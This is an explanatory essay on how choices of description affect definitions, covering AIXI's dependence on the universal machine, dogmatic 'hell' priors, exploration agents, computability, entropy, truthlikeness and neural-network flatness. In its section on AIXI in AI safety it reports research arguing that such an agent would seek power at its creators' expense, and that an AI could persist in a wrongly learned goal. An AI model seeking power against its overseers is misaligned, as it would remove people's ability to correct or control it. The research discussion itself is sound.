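The usual defense of an arbitrary machine, that data will correct its mistakes, works better for a predictor than for an agent like AIXI, whose data depend partly on its actions. Even with the gruesome machine, a predictor makes the strange prediction only once, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. But if a strange prior leads an agent never to open a certain door, the agent won't find out what is behind it, and what it does see may never conflict with the prior.

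Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, the best-known theory of an ideal agent, in 2000 by combining Solomonoff induction with decision theory. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. Three years later, Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the choice of universal machine, which the definition leaves open. With an unlucky choice, AIXI can follow almost any policy, including very bad ones.

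### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the next action for every possible history, and an environment gives the probability of each possible percept after every history and action.

The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the reward we can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. A common choice is to shrink rewards by a factor γ at each step:

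V(π, ν) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards 44 or more steps away together receive less than 1% of the total weight.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses a mixture ξ of all the computable ones (and some that a computer can only approximate):

ξ = Σ w(ν) × ν, where w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Here K(ν) is the complexity of ν on the chosen universal machine. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ, and it updates the weights as percepts arrive.

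For example, suppose an agent can pull either of two levers, A or B. It knows that A always gives a reward of 0.3, and it assigns probability 1/2 to B always giving 0.9 and 1/2 to B always giving 0. If it sticks to A, the value is 0.3. If it tries B once and then sticks to the better lever, the value with γ = 0.9 is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.585. AIXI would therefore try B. It has no separate rule for gathering information and does so only when it expects this to increase the value.

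*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward when we average over environments using AIXI's own prior, though AIXI doesn't get the most reward in every environment. Any agent that maximizes expected reward under its own prior is optimal in this sense, so this kind of optimality doesn't show that the prior is good.

As AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. But this guarantee covers only the actions AIXI takes. If it always pulls A, it will learn A's reward, but its beliefs about B may stay wrong forever. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment, and Leike and Hutter later showed how badly it can fail.

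### Scrambled actions

Their first example is the indifference prior, which applies to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps, m, and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. We modify an ordinary machine so that it reads m extra bits before each program. If the first extra bit is 1, the new machine swaps the agent's first action for the other one before passing it to the program. The second bit does the same for the second action, and so on.

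The prior makes every string of m extra bits equally likely, so the program receives a random action whatever the agent does. If the program gives a reward of 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B, the agent expects 0.6 from either. If it pulls A and gets 0.9, it can conclude that the machine swapped this action, but the machine uses each extra bit only once, so the agent has learned nothing about its next pull. Every policy has the same value and is therefore optimal, so what AIXI does depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule we give it.

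This machine is easy to distrust because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and we have to build it for a particular lifetime. If rewards after step m still count, the extra bits run out and the agent's actions begin to matter. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machine unnatural, though they note that prediction has a similar weakness when strings are short.

### The fear of hell

The second example, the dogmatic prior, also works for agents that never stop caring about the future. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always pull A". Now imagine an environment, ν, that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. They define a new mixture,

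ξ′ = 1/2 × ν + ε/2 × ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This mixture is still universal, because every environment in ξ keeps some positive weight, and some universal machine produces it.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε and the agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.91, however long the agent runs. Deviating from π is worth nothing if ν is the true environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most about 0.091. Following π has the same value as it does under ξ, since ν agrees with ξ there. As long as that value is more than 0.1, the agent follows π.

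Suppose that A gives a reward of 0.3 every time, B gives 0.9, and π is "always pull A". As the agent pulls A, it learns to expect 0.3, which is more than 0.091, so it never tries B. It also has to expect more than 0.1 at the start, which Leike and Hutter can ensure for any number of steps by making ε small enough. Even if the ordinary part of the agent's prior were certain that B gives 0.9, trying B would be worth only 0.082. A single pull of B would disprove ν, under which B gives nothing, but the agent considers that pull too dangerous. It therefore gets a third of the reward it could have had, even though its estimate of A, the only option it has tried, is accurate.

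The agent would leave A only if A's reward were very low. If A's reward were 0.05 and B's expected reward were 0.9 under the ordinary part of the prior, trying B would be better, because its expected reward under the whole prior would be 0.082.

A dogmatic agent can also do worse than a random one. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, π could be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. An agent with the dogmatic prior for π then averages 1/3 per bit, while a random agent averages 1/2.

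Commenters on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong post about the result, asked whether the agent is doing anything wrong. They argued that staying put is sensible if you think you are probably one step from hell, and that every agent needs some prior. This is right, but it moves the fault from the agent's reasoning to its prior. People had hoped that a universal prior would be good enough because it excludes nothing computable, but the dogmatic prior excludes nothing computable either.

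### A difference of four bits

The machine behind the example is not so different from ordinary ones that we can dismiss the example. Leike and Hutter calculated the lengths of the compilers and found that the machine with the dogmatic prior can imitate the ordinary machine with −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1.

| ε | Extra bits | Agent conforms if it expects more than | Deviating is worth at most |
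|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.001 | just under 0.001 |

A constant of 4 adds at most 4 bits to a predictor's total loss, but the agent at the levers loses 0.6 in reward at every step, forever. Even a constant of one bit is enough to keep an agent on a lever that gives a reward of 0.6 when the other gives 0.9.

In the other direction, the ordinary machine needs a program that describes the machine itself, the policy π and ε, plus a constant number of bits. This program is short for a policy like "always pull A", so a limit on compiler lengths is unlikely to exclude dogmatic machines. In the first direction, a limit of 829 bits, the length of Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter, would allow an ε of about 10^(−250). An agent with that prior would follow π unless it expected almost no reward from doing so.

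The invariance theorem helps a predictor only because differences between machines show up as losses, and each loss reduces the weight of the hypothesis that caused it. The hell hypothesis causes no losses while the agent obeys it, so its weight is not reduced.

### Intelligence scores

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on the same mixture. They understood intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined the score of a policy as its average value over all computable environments:

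Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν).

This equals the policy's value in ξ, so AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, provided we use the same machine to build the agent and to score it.

AIXI can get nearly the lowest score if it is built on one machine and scored on another. We choose a computable policy that scores very badly on the scoring machine, then build AIXI on a machine whose dogmatic prior makes it follow that policy. We can also keep AIXI the same and change the scoring machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left of two buttons. We choose a scoring machine that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where pressing the left button first leads to a reward of 0 forever and pressing the right leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI now scores less than 0.001, while a program that presses the right button and then does nothing scores more than 0.999. If we swap the buttons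 in the environment, the ranking reverses.

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine on which that policy scores as close to the maximum as we like. Changing the machine can therefore reverse the order of any two agents that differ in their first action, as squaring the Mohs numbers reversed the order of the two boxes of minerals, rather than just shift every score by a constant. Even if everyone agreed on one machine, we still wouldn't know whether the top-ranked agents were intelligent.

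Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard doesn't depend on the machine, because its definition doesn't use the weights, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets it. If another policy does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. We can then describe an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does and 0 forever to one that doesn't. The other policy does worse there, so it isn't at least as good as π in every environment.

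This works for any π, including one that always presses the same button, and the environment is always computable because it needs to store only one history and one action. Pareto optimality does not depend on the choice of machine, but it is useless as a standard for agents that face every computable environment.

### Making the agent explore

The agent's mistakes last only because it doesn't test them, so one remedy is to make it try actions that it doesn't expect to be rewarding. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time. In the lever example, pulling B could settle whether hell is real. If the ordinary part of the prior is certain that B gives some reward, the agent expects to gain about 0.44 bits from settling that question. This figure doesn't change while the agent pulls A, so the threshold eventually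 falls below it and the agent tries B. BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible value approaches 0 in every computable environment, whatever machine we choose.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, 2016) proves a similar result for an older method. A Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then picks again. With ε = 0.1, about one pick in eleven comes from the ordinary part of the prior. B is the better lever in some of those environments, so the agent soon pulls it.

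Leike and Hutter had listed as impossible a stronger standard, which requires the shortfall itself, not just its average, to go to 0. But the proof behind that claim covers only agents that never act at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that meets the stronger standard if it doesn't look too far ahead. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

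None of these guarantees limits the delay independently of the machine. If the ordinary part of the prior has weight ε, a Thompson sampling agent needs to sample about 1/ε environments to get one from that part. That is 1,000 samples for ε = 0.001, but an unworkable 10^250 for ε = 10^(−250). With exploration, the prior eventually stops mattering for agents, roughly as the convergence theorems show it does for predictors.

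Exploration also carries a risk that prediction doesn't. BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment can't avoid this if the true environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. Such an agent must try every computable course of action again and again in any recognizable situation that keeps coming up.

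Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent had jumped off a wall five times and then stopped for good. Some computable environment matches everything the agent will ever see but would give maximal reward forever after a sixth jump. In that environment, the agent would keep missing this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal after all. The same reasoning applies to every later jump. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 0.005%. The agent ends up either destroyed or unable to reach any situation in which it could destroy itself. An agent stuck in a trap can even count as optimal, because the standard requires only the best that is still possible from there.

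Cohen and colleagues therefore find it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring at some point. In their example, one action always pays 1/2. Another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to it never paying. With γ = 0.9, testing the second action at the start is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first. If the agent tests at step 100 and gets nothing, another test is worth at most 0.455, so it stops testing and won't find out if the action starts paying at step 101.

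Nobody rigged this prior, and giving up seems sensible. So to say an agent explores too little, we need some view of what it should have expected to find. A commenter on the LessWrong post made the same point with two theories of physics that fit all existing data. An experiment could decide between them, but would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, so no fixed rate of exploration can settle the question.

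Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, such as a human, choose the action when it expects to learn enough from this. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it. In the lever example, a mentor who sometimes pulls B would free Mentee from the dogmatic prior, but one who only ever pulls A would not, and Mentee would then be guaranteed no more than 0.3. We also have to trust that the mentor won't do anything disastrous.

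### Other ways out

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a protected learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try many actions. This would fix the agent in the lever example, since one forced pull of B disproves the original hell hypothesis. But another commenter asked how the operator could know when the agent had tried enough. We can easily construct a prior that survives the training by favoring a hypothesis in which B leads to hell only after step one million, when the operator has left. By then the agent may have seen B give a reward of 0.9 thousands of times, but the new hypothesis predicted those rewards too, so it keeps its probability of 0.91 and the agent goes back to A. This is the gruesome machine again, except that the agent will never see the equivalent of the million-and-first zero, because it no longer pulls B. The first commenter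 accepted that the method works only for a vaguely defined range of good priors.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, assumes that environments are ergodic, so that an agent can always get from any state to any other. This rules out hell, which an agent can never leave. Leike and Hutter note that an agent with a Bayesian prior over such environments does learn to act optimally if the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and if the agent looks further ahead as it ages. The second condition helps because what the agent loses by running one test stays the same while the future that could benefit from it grows. Ergodicity is a reasonable assumption for a computer game that starts again after every defeat, but not for a world in which agents can break things permanently. In such a world, an agent designed for ergodic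 environments may take risks that it can't recover from.

An agent can also look only one step ahead. Leike and Hutter report that AIXI then succeeds at predicting sequences, because "no threat of hell can deter it". Under the policy that gets every third bit right, the agent learns that obeying brings no reward on the other two steps, so it loses nothing by disobeying on them. But this doesn't help in every task. Lever A gives a reward of 0.3 at every step, and under the hell hypothesis the very first pull of B gives 0. An agent that looks one step ahead still compares 0.3 with at most 0.091 and stays with A. It also couldn't plan to give up reward now for more later, which is much of what people want from an intelligent agent.

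The remaining option is to rule out unnatural machines. Some commenters expected an ordinary programming language such as C++ to avoid the problem, because somebody has to add the hell hypothesis on purpose. This seems likely for the exact environment Leike and Hutter built, but nobody has proved it, and milder superstitions may have short programs in many languages. Müller's theorem shows that we can't pick out a preferred machine just by how easily machines imitate each other. A good machine also wouldn't protect AIXI from a hostile environment, because whatever its first action is, some computable environment punishes the agent forever for taking it.

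### Is there an invariance theorem for agents now?

No theorem like the one for predictors can hold for AIXI as Hutter defined it. Such a theorem would cap the total reward that AIXI can lose through a change of machine at some function of the compiler lengths. The agent at the levers is a counterexample, since it loses 0.6 at every step with compilers only a few bits long. Later work can only get such a theorem by changing the agent, restricting the environments or restricting the machines.

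Recent progress has mostly concerned prediction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies neural networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction on one machine, and finds that their average-case guarantee keeps its form when we evaluate them against a different machine. The change adds a penalty with two terms, one that grows with the compiler constant c and one proportional to 4^c times the network's training error. The bound doesn't grow with the number of predictions, but for c = 10 the factor 4^c is about a million, so the network would have to be extremely accurate.

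In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) stop looking for a neutral machine and instead give the machine access to everything the predictor already knows, such as a copy of the World Wide Web. They favor programs that are short given that information. Another predictor can then do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data. But they measure success by log loss, which can't separate the hell hypothesis from the ordinary mixture because both predict the agent's percepts exactly as well. Records of other agents that pulled B without harm might help in practice, though a hypothesis in which only this agent is punished would fit those records too.

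*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the negative result that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and recommends exploration. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to goals other than reward and say that objective guarantees are difficult to prove for agents this general.

The closest thing to an invariance result is a theorem about a different agent, AIQI, which Kim and Lee (2026) define in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIQI predicts its own future rewards directly instead of modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but acts at random at a fixed rate. Kim and Lee prove that its value eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best possible. The theorem holds for every prior that gives some weight to the truth about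 the rewards AIQI will receive, so the exact weights don't affect this long-run guarantee. To come within 0.1 of the optimum with γ = 0.99, their bound allows one random choice in 10,000 steps. AIQI never stops making random choices, so it has the same problem as the other exploring agents in a world with irreversible mistakes.

### AIXI in AI safety

AI safety researchers use AIXI as a model of a very capable agent that pursues a goal. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, because power helps secure future rewards. AIXI Labs, a safety organization that Wyeth and others announced in July 2026, calls AIXI the leading mathematical model of artificial superintelligence and studies safer variants of it.

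On a machine with a dogmatic prior for "do nothing", AIXI does nothing for as long as it expects some reward to keep arriving. So the claim that AIXI would seek power holds only for certain priors. Those may be the priors that matter, since nobody is likely to build a superintelligence that does nothing, but the argument then needs a premise about which priors real systems have.

AIXI Labs also says it believes that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful, and admits that the claim needs to be made more rigorous. A rigorous claim would have to restrict which versions of AIXI count. Leike and Hutter proved that for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the only optimal one on some universal machine, at least for the histories that the policy can lead to. Without a restriction, every such agent is already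 a version of AIXI.

Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (March 2026) treats bad priors as part of AI safety. If AIXI gives too much weight to a harmful hypothesis about where rewards come from, it may keep believing that hypothesis because it never runs the test that would refute it. From outside, this could look like an AI system that learned the wrong goal in training. Wyeth also thinks that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only asymptotically at best, so he looks for guarantees that still hold when quantities change by constant factors. The dogmatic prior is a severe test of such guarantees, because a 4-bit change is a factor of only 16. Mentee's guarantee passes, since it holds for any prior of finite entropy that gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy.

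## How reliable is representation dependence as a sign of a bad definition?

The principle of indifference, Carnap's functions, Solomonoff induction and AIXI all give different answers under different descriptions. But we can't judge how reliable this warning sign is from these four cases, because people discuss them largely for that failure. We also need to know whether good definitions give the same answers when the description changes, and whether some bad ones do too.

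### Three definitions of computability

Informally, a function is computable if someone could work out its values by following fixed instructions, given unlimited time and paper but no insight. In the 1930s mathematicians made this idea precise in three different ways. Alonzo Church used lambda calculus, Kurt Gödel defined recursive functions by systems of equations, and Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. Church, Turing and Stephen Kleene then proved that the three definitions define the same functions.

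The proofs that Turing machines and lambda calculus compute the same functions resemble the compiler argument for Solomonoff induction. Each system can simulate the other, so a function with a program in one also has a program in the other. Adding an interpreter makes the program longer, which matters for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, but not for whether a program exists.

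*On Formalism Freeness* (Kennedy, 2012) quotes a 1946 lecture in which Gödel said that Turing's concept of computability was important largely because it gave an "absolute definition", one that doesn't depend on the choice of formalism. He contrasted it with provability, where no single formal system covers everything we could prove, because any system leads us to new axioms that are just as evident as the old ones.

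Gödel called it "a kind of miracle" that computability avoids this problem. Suppose we number all programs and define a function that runs program n on input n and adds 1 to the result. This function seems to differ from every function on the list, but we can compute it, so its program must be on the list, say at number 500. On input 500, that program would have to output 1 more than its own output, so it never finishes. This is not a contradiction because the list includes programs that sometimes run forever. Putnam's similar argument does defeat computable predictors, because a predictor has to give an answer at every step.

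Even computability can depend on notation. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. But if we renumbered the programs so that those that finish had even numbers and the rest had odd ones, a machine could tell whether a program finishes from the last digit of its number. We have a good reason to exclude this numbering, since nobody could convert ordinary programs into it without already knowing which ones finish. That reason doesn't apply to "grue", because converting between "green" and "grue" is easy.

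### One tape or two

The time a computation takes depends much more on the machine. A palindrome is a string that reads the same in both directions, such as 0110110. A Turing machine with two tapes can recognize one by copying the string onto the second tape, returning one head to the start, and comparing the copies in opposite directions. This takes about 3n steps for a string of n symbols. With one tape, the obvious method is to compare the first symbol with the last, then the second with the second-to-last, and so on, moving the head across the string for each comparison. This takes about n²/2 steps. For 1,000 symbols, that is about 500,000 steps instead of 3,000.

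A cleverer program can't avoid this quadratic growth. York University's *Time lower bound for palindromes* (2008) explains that the head can carry only a little information on each trip, so it has to make many. The proof uses a record of the machine's internal state each time the head crosses a given boundary between two squares. Consider palindromes whose middle third is all zeros. If two of them had the same record at a boundary in the middle third, we could join the left part of one to the right part of the other, and the machine would accept the result even though it isn't a palindrome. Each palindrome therefore needs its own record at each of these boundaries. There are 2^(n/3) such palindromes and relatively few short records, so the average record must have length proportional to n. Adding the crossings at all n/3 boundaries gives a number of steps proportional to n². Katz (2007),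 in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, uses a similar argument to separate one-tape from two-tape machines.

Computer scientists often use a coarser concept, solvability in polynomial time, that doesn't depend on the number of tapes. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some program solves it in at most about n^k steps, for some fixed k. Lecture notes from UC San Diego explain how a one-tape machine can imitate a machine with several tapes. It keeps the contents of all the tapes on its own tape and sweeps across them to imitate each step. If the original computation takes T steps, where T is at least n, the imitation takes at most about T² steps. So n³ steps may become n⁶, which is still polynomial.

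This agreement might not extend to every physical computer. A quantum computer can factor large numbers in polynomial time, and if ordinary computers can't, even this concept depends on the kind of machine.

Polynomial time achieves its invariance by ignoring differences that sometimes matter. A program that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time, although it needs 10^100 steps for an input of ten symbols. One that takes 2^(n/1,000) steps needs only 1,024 steps for 10,000 symbols, but it doesn't run in polynomial time. So people choosing between two programs often compare actual running times, which depend on the machine. That dependence isn't a problem if they know which machine will run the program.

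### Entropy in meters and centimeters

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, derived his formula for the entropy of a finite list of possibilities from a few plausible requirements, but for continuous quantities he just replaced the sum with an integral. The result, differential entropy, depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 meter. In meters, its probability density is 1, so the entropy is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In centimeters, the density is 1/100 and the entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. In kilometers, the entropy is about −9.97 bits.

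We need the 6.64 bits to record which of the 100 centimeters the length falls in. Recording which meter it falls in takes no bits, because there is only one possibility. Recording the length exactly could take infinitely many. So the number of bits depends on a level of precision, and in the integral the unit sets that precision, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Relative entropy instead compares a density f with a reference density m, using the integral of f log₂(f/m). Suppose m is spread evenly from 0 to 1 meter, and we learn that the length is less than 25 centimeters, so f is spread evenly over the first quarter. In meters f is 4 and m is 1, and in centimeters they are 1/25 and 1/100. The ratio is 4 in both units, so the relative entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Switching from length to area doesn't change the relative entropy either, because it divides both densities by the same slope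 at each point.

Jaynes reached the same formula, apart from its sign, by starting with a finite number of points and packing them more and more densely along the line. He had to specify how densely the points lie in each region, and m is that density.

Someone at the cube factory who used relative entropy would still have to choose between a reference that is even over lengths and one that is even over areas. But sometimes the question determines the reference. In Wentworth's example, we wanted to know how much information one variable carries about another, so the reference is the distribution they would have if they were unrelated. The relative entropy of their actual distribution to this reference is called mutual information, and it measures the information that Pearson's coefficient missed. When one variable is 1, 10 or 100 and the other is its logarithm, each matching pair has a probability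 of 1/3, compared with 1/9 if the variables were unrelated. The mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, on any scale.

### Hot, rainy and Minnesotan

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to explain how science can make progress even if all its theories are false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), he proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has extra true consequences without any extra false ones, or avoids some false consequences without losing any true ones.

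Translating theories into another language doesn't affect this comparison, because it doesn't change what follows from a theory or which of those consequences are true. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition never ranks one false theory above another. Let A and B be false theories, and suppose A has a true consequence t that B lacks. Because A is false, it also has a false consequence f. Then "f and t" is a false consequence of A but not of B, because B doesn't imply t. So A has an extra false consequence as well as an extra true one.

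Suppose instead that B has a false consequence g that A lacks. The sentence "either f is false or g is true" is true because f is false, and B implies it because B implies g. A doesn't imply it, because A implies f and would then also imply g. So B also has a true consequence that A lacks.

Tichý suggested counting errors instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A theory that it is cold, rainy and windy has one error, while a theory that it is cold, dry and still has three, so the first is closer to the truth. Miller replied that the ranking depends on the vocabulary. Let "Minnesotan" mean "hot if and only if rainy", and "Arizonan" mean "hot if and only if windy". The actual weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Cold, rainy and windy weather is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan, so the theory that had one error now has three. Cold, dry and still weather is both, because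 "if and only if" also holds when both sides are false, so the theory that had three errors now has one.

| Theory | Errors over hot, rainy, windy | Errors over hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

As with "grue", we can't dismiss the new words for having more complicated definitions, since someone who started with them could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

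Some defenders of error counting reply that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" are more natural properties than "Minnesotan". We might discover the natural properties through science, for instance by finding out which ones take part in causes and effects. But until we know them, it is hard to estimate how close a theory is to the truth. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. If the ordinary words name the natural properties, "cold, rainy, windy" must be closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", whatever the rest of the weather is like. We can't draw this conclusion if "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" might name them instead.

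Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. Changing only "hot" to "cold" in a description of the true weather gives a different neighboring possibility in each vocabulary, and Tichý held that a possibility's identity depends partly on its neighbors. On this view there is no reversal, because the theories in the last column are not translations of the ones in the first. But then two groups of weather researchers using different vocabularies couldn't compare their theories even after watching the same sky. The encyclopedia concludes that anyone who believes in scientific progress will need to say that some vocabularies really are better than others.

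Rankings can also reverse for measured quantities, as Miller (1975) showed in *The accuracy of predictions*. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, gives an example in which two theories predict the values of two quantities, which could be the velocities u and v of two objects:

| | u | v | v − 2u | 2v − 3u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
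| Theory 2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Truth | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

Theory 2 is more accurate about both velocities, but Theory 1 is more accurate about both quantities on the right. If we call those quantities a and b, we can recover the velocities with the same formulas by swapping u and v with a and b, which gives u = b − 2a and v = 2b − 3a.

*Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) proposes taking account of the errors and uncertainties in observations and predictions. One standard way to do this is to measure distances in units of the typical error. Suppose our instruments measure each velocity with an independent error of about 0.1. Theory 2 is then 1 unit from the truth and Theory 1 is about 2.7 units from it. The errors in a and b are larger and no longer independent, but once we allow for this, we get the same two distances. The distances stay the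 same under any change of variables like Miller's, where the new quantities are sums of multiples of the old ones. The accuracy of the instruments serves the same purpose here as the reference distribution did for entropy. But the weather theories have nothing comparable, unless we have some reason to treat a mistake about rain as bigger or smaller than a mistake about being Minnesotan.

### Flat minima

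Machine learning has a more recent example. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to reduce its loss (a measure of how badly it does on the training examples). Many researchers believe a network will generalize better, or do better on new data, if training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. A common measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along each weight and is low at a flat minimum.

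A network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is 0 for both the weights (1, 1) and the weights (10, 0.1). At a minimum, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, is 2w₁² + 2w₂². This is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. By this measure, the second minimum is about 50 times as sharp as the first, although the two networks generalize equally well because they give the same output for every input.

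Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, applied this kind of rescaling to a common type of network that replaces negative values with 0 between layers. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number doesn't change the function the network computes, but it can make the trace as large as we like.

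Dinh and colleagues also studied a definition based on the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. In our example, the loss is below 0.01 when the product w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. This region gets narrower as w₁ grows, but it never ends, and its area is infinite. They proved that the volume is infinite at every minimum of such a network with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer's weights are all 0. Rescaling therefore can't change the result, but the definition also gives the same result for all of these minima.

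Later measures were designed to keep the distinctions and remove the dependence. Adding 0.1 to a weight of 10 is a small change, but adding it to a weight of 0.1 doubles the weight. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore measures changes relative to the size of each weight. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for adaptive sharpness under small random changes. Apart from a constant factor, the formula multiplies each curvature by the square of the corresponding weight and adds the results. In our example this gives 2w₂² × w₁² + 2w₁² × w₂², which is 4 for both pairs.

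Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, instead looked for a measure they could prove was connected to generalization. Their relative flatness accounts for the size of the weights and needs only one layer of the network. They showed that it is the main predictor of generalization if the training data are representative and examples that give that layer similar inputs nearly always have the same correct label. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information, which is also the basis of Jeffreys' prior.

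Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats weight settings as a single point if a symmetry such as rescaling turns one into another, and measures the curvature of the loss on the space of these points. Miyagawa proves that this curvature is at most 2B/η if training is stable near the solution, meaning roughly that a step doesn't increase small deviations on average. Here B is the number of examples in each training step and η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. In an experiment with a small network, the curvature stayed within this limit for all 11 stable combinations of B and η. With further assumptions about the data, low curvature guarantees good generalization.

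But this doesn't remove every choice, because Miyagawa still has to assume a fixed way of measuring distances between the points. In our example, each point corresponds to a value of the product p = w₁w₂. The loss (p − 1)² has a curvature of 2 at the minimum if we measure distances by p, but 2/9 if we measure them by p³.

Networks have redundancies besides rescaling. Many classifiers compute a score for each label and convert the scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 102, 101 and 100. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that weight changes that shift all the scores equally can make one substitute for flatness grow without limit.

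It isn't always obvious which networks should count as the same. Multiplying a classifier's final scores by a large number doesn't change any label, but it makes the classifier more confident. If the classifier already labels every training example correctly, this also brings adaptive sharpness close to 0. Someone who cares only about the labels would want to remove this effect, while someone who also cares about the probabilities might not. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) reports a growing view that the changes a measure ignores are part of its scientific meaning, not a technical detail.

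### When the sign misleads

A definition can pass the test by failing to distinguish things. On Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another, and the volume definition makes all minima equally flat. Carnap's c† still gives 1/2 when we add "heavy" to the language, because evidence about some individuals never changes the probabilities it assigns to others. The test can't detect this fault, but we can often find it just as quickly by checking whether the definition distinguishes two cases that clearly differ.

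An invariant definition that makes distinctions but captures the wrong concept is harder to detect. Gödel hoped that someone could define definability as absolutely as Turing had defined computability. One candidate was constructibility. We build the constructible sets in stages, and each stage adds the sets that a formula can define from the earlier ones. Kennedy, with Menachem Magidor and Jouko Väänänen, found that we get the same sets if we write the formulas in any of several stronger logics, so constructibility is fairly independent of the formalism.

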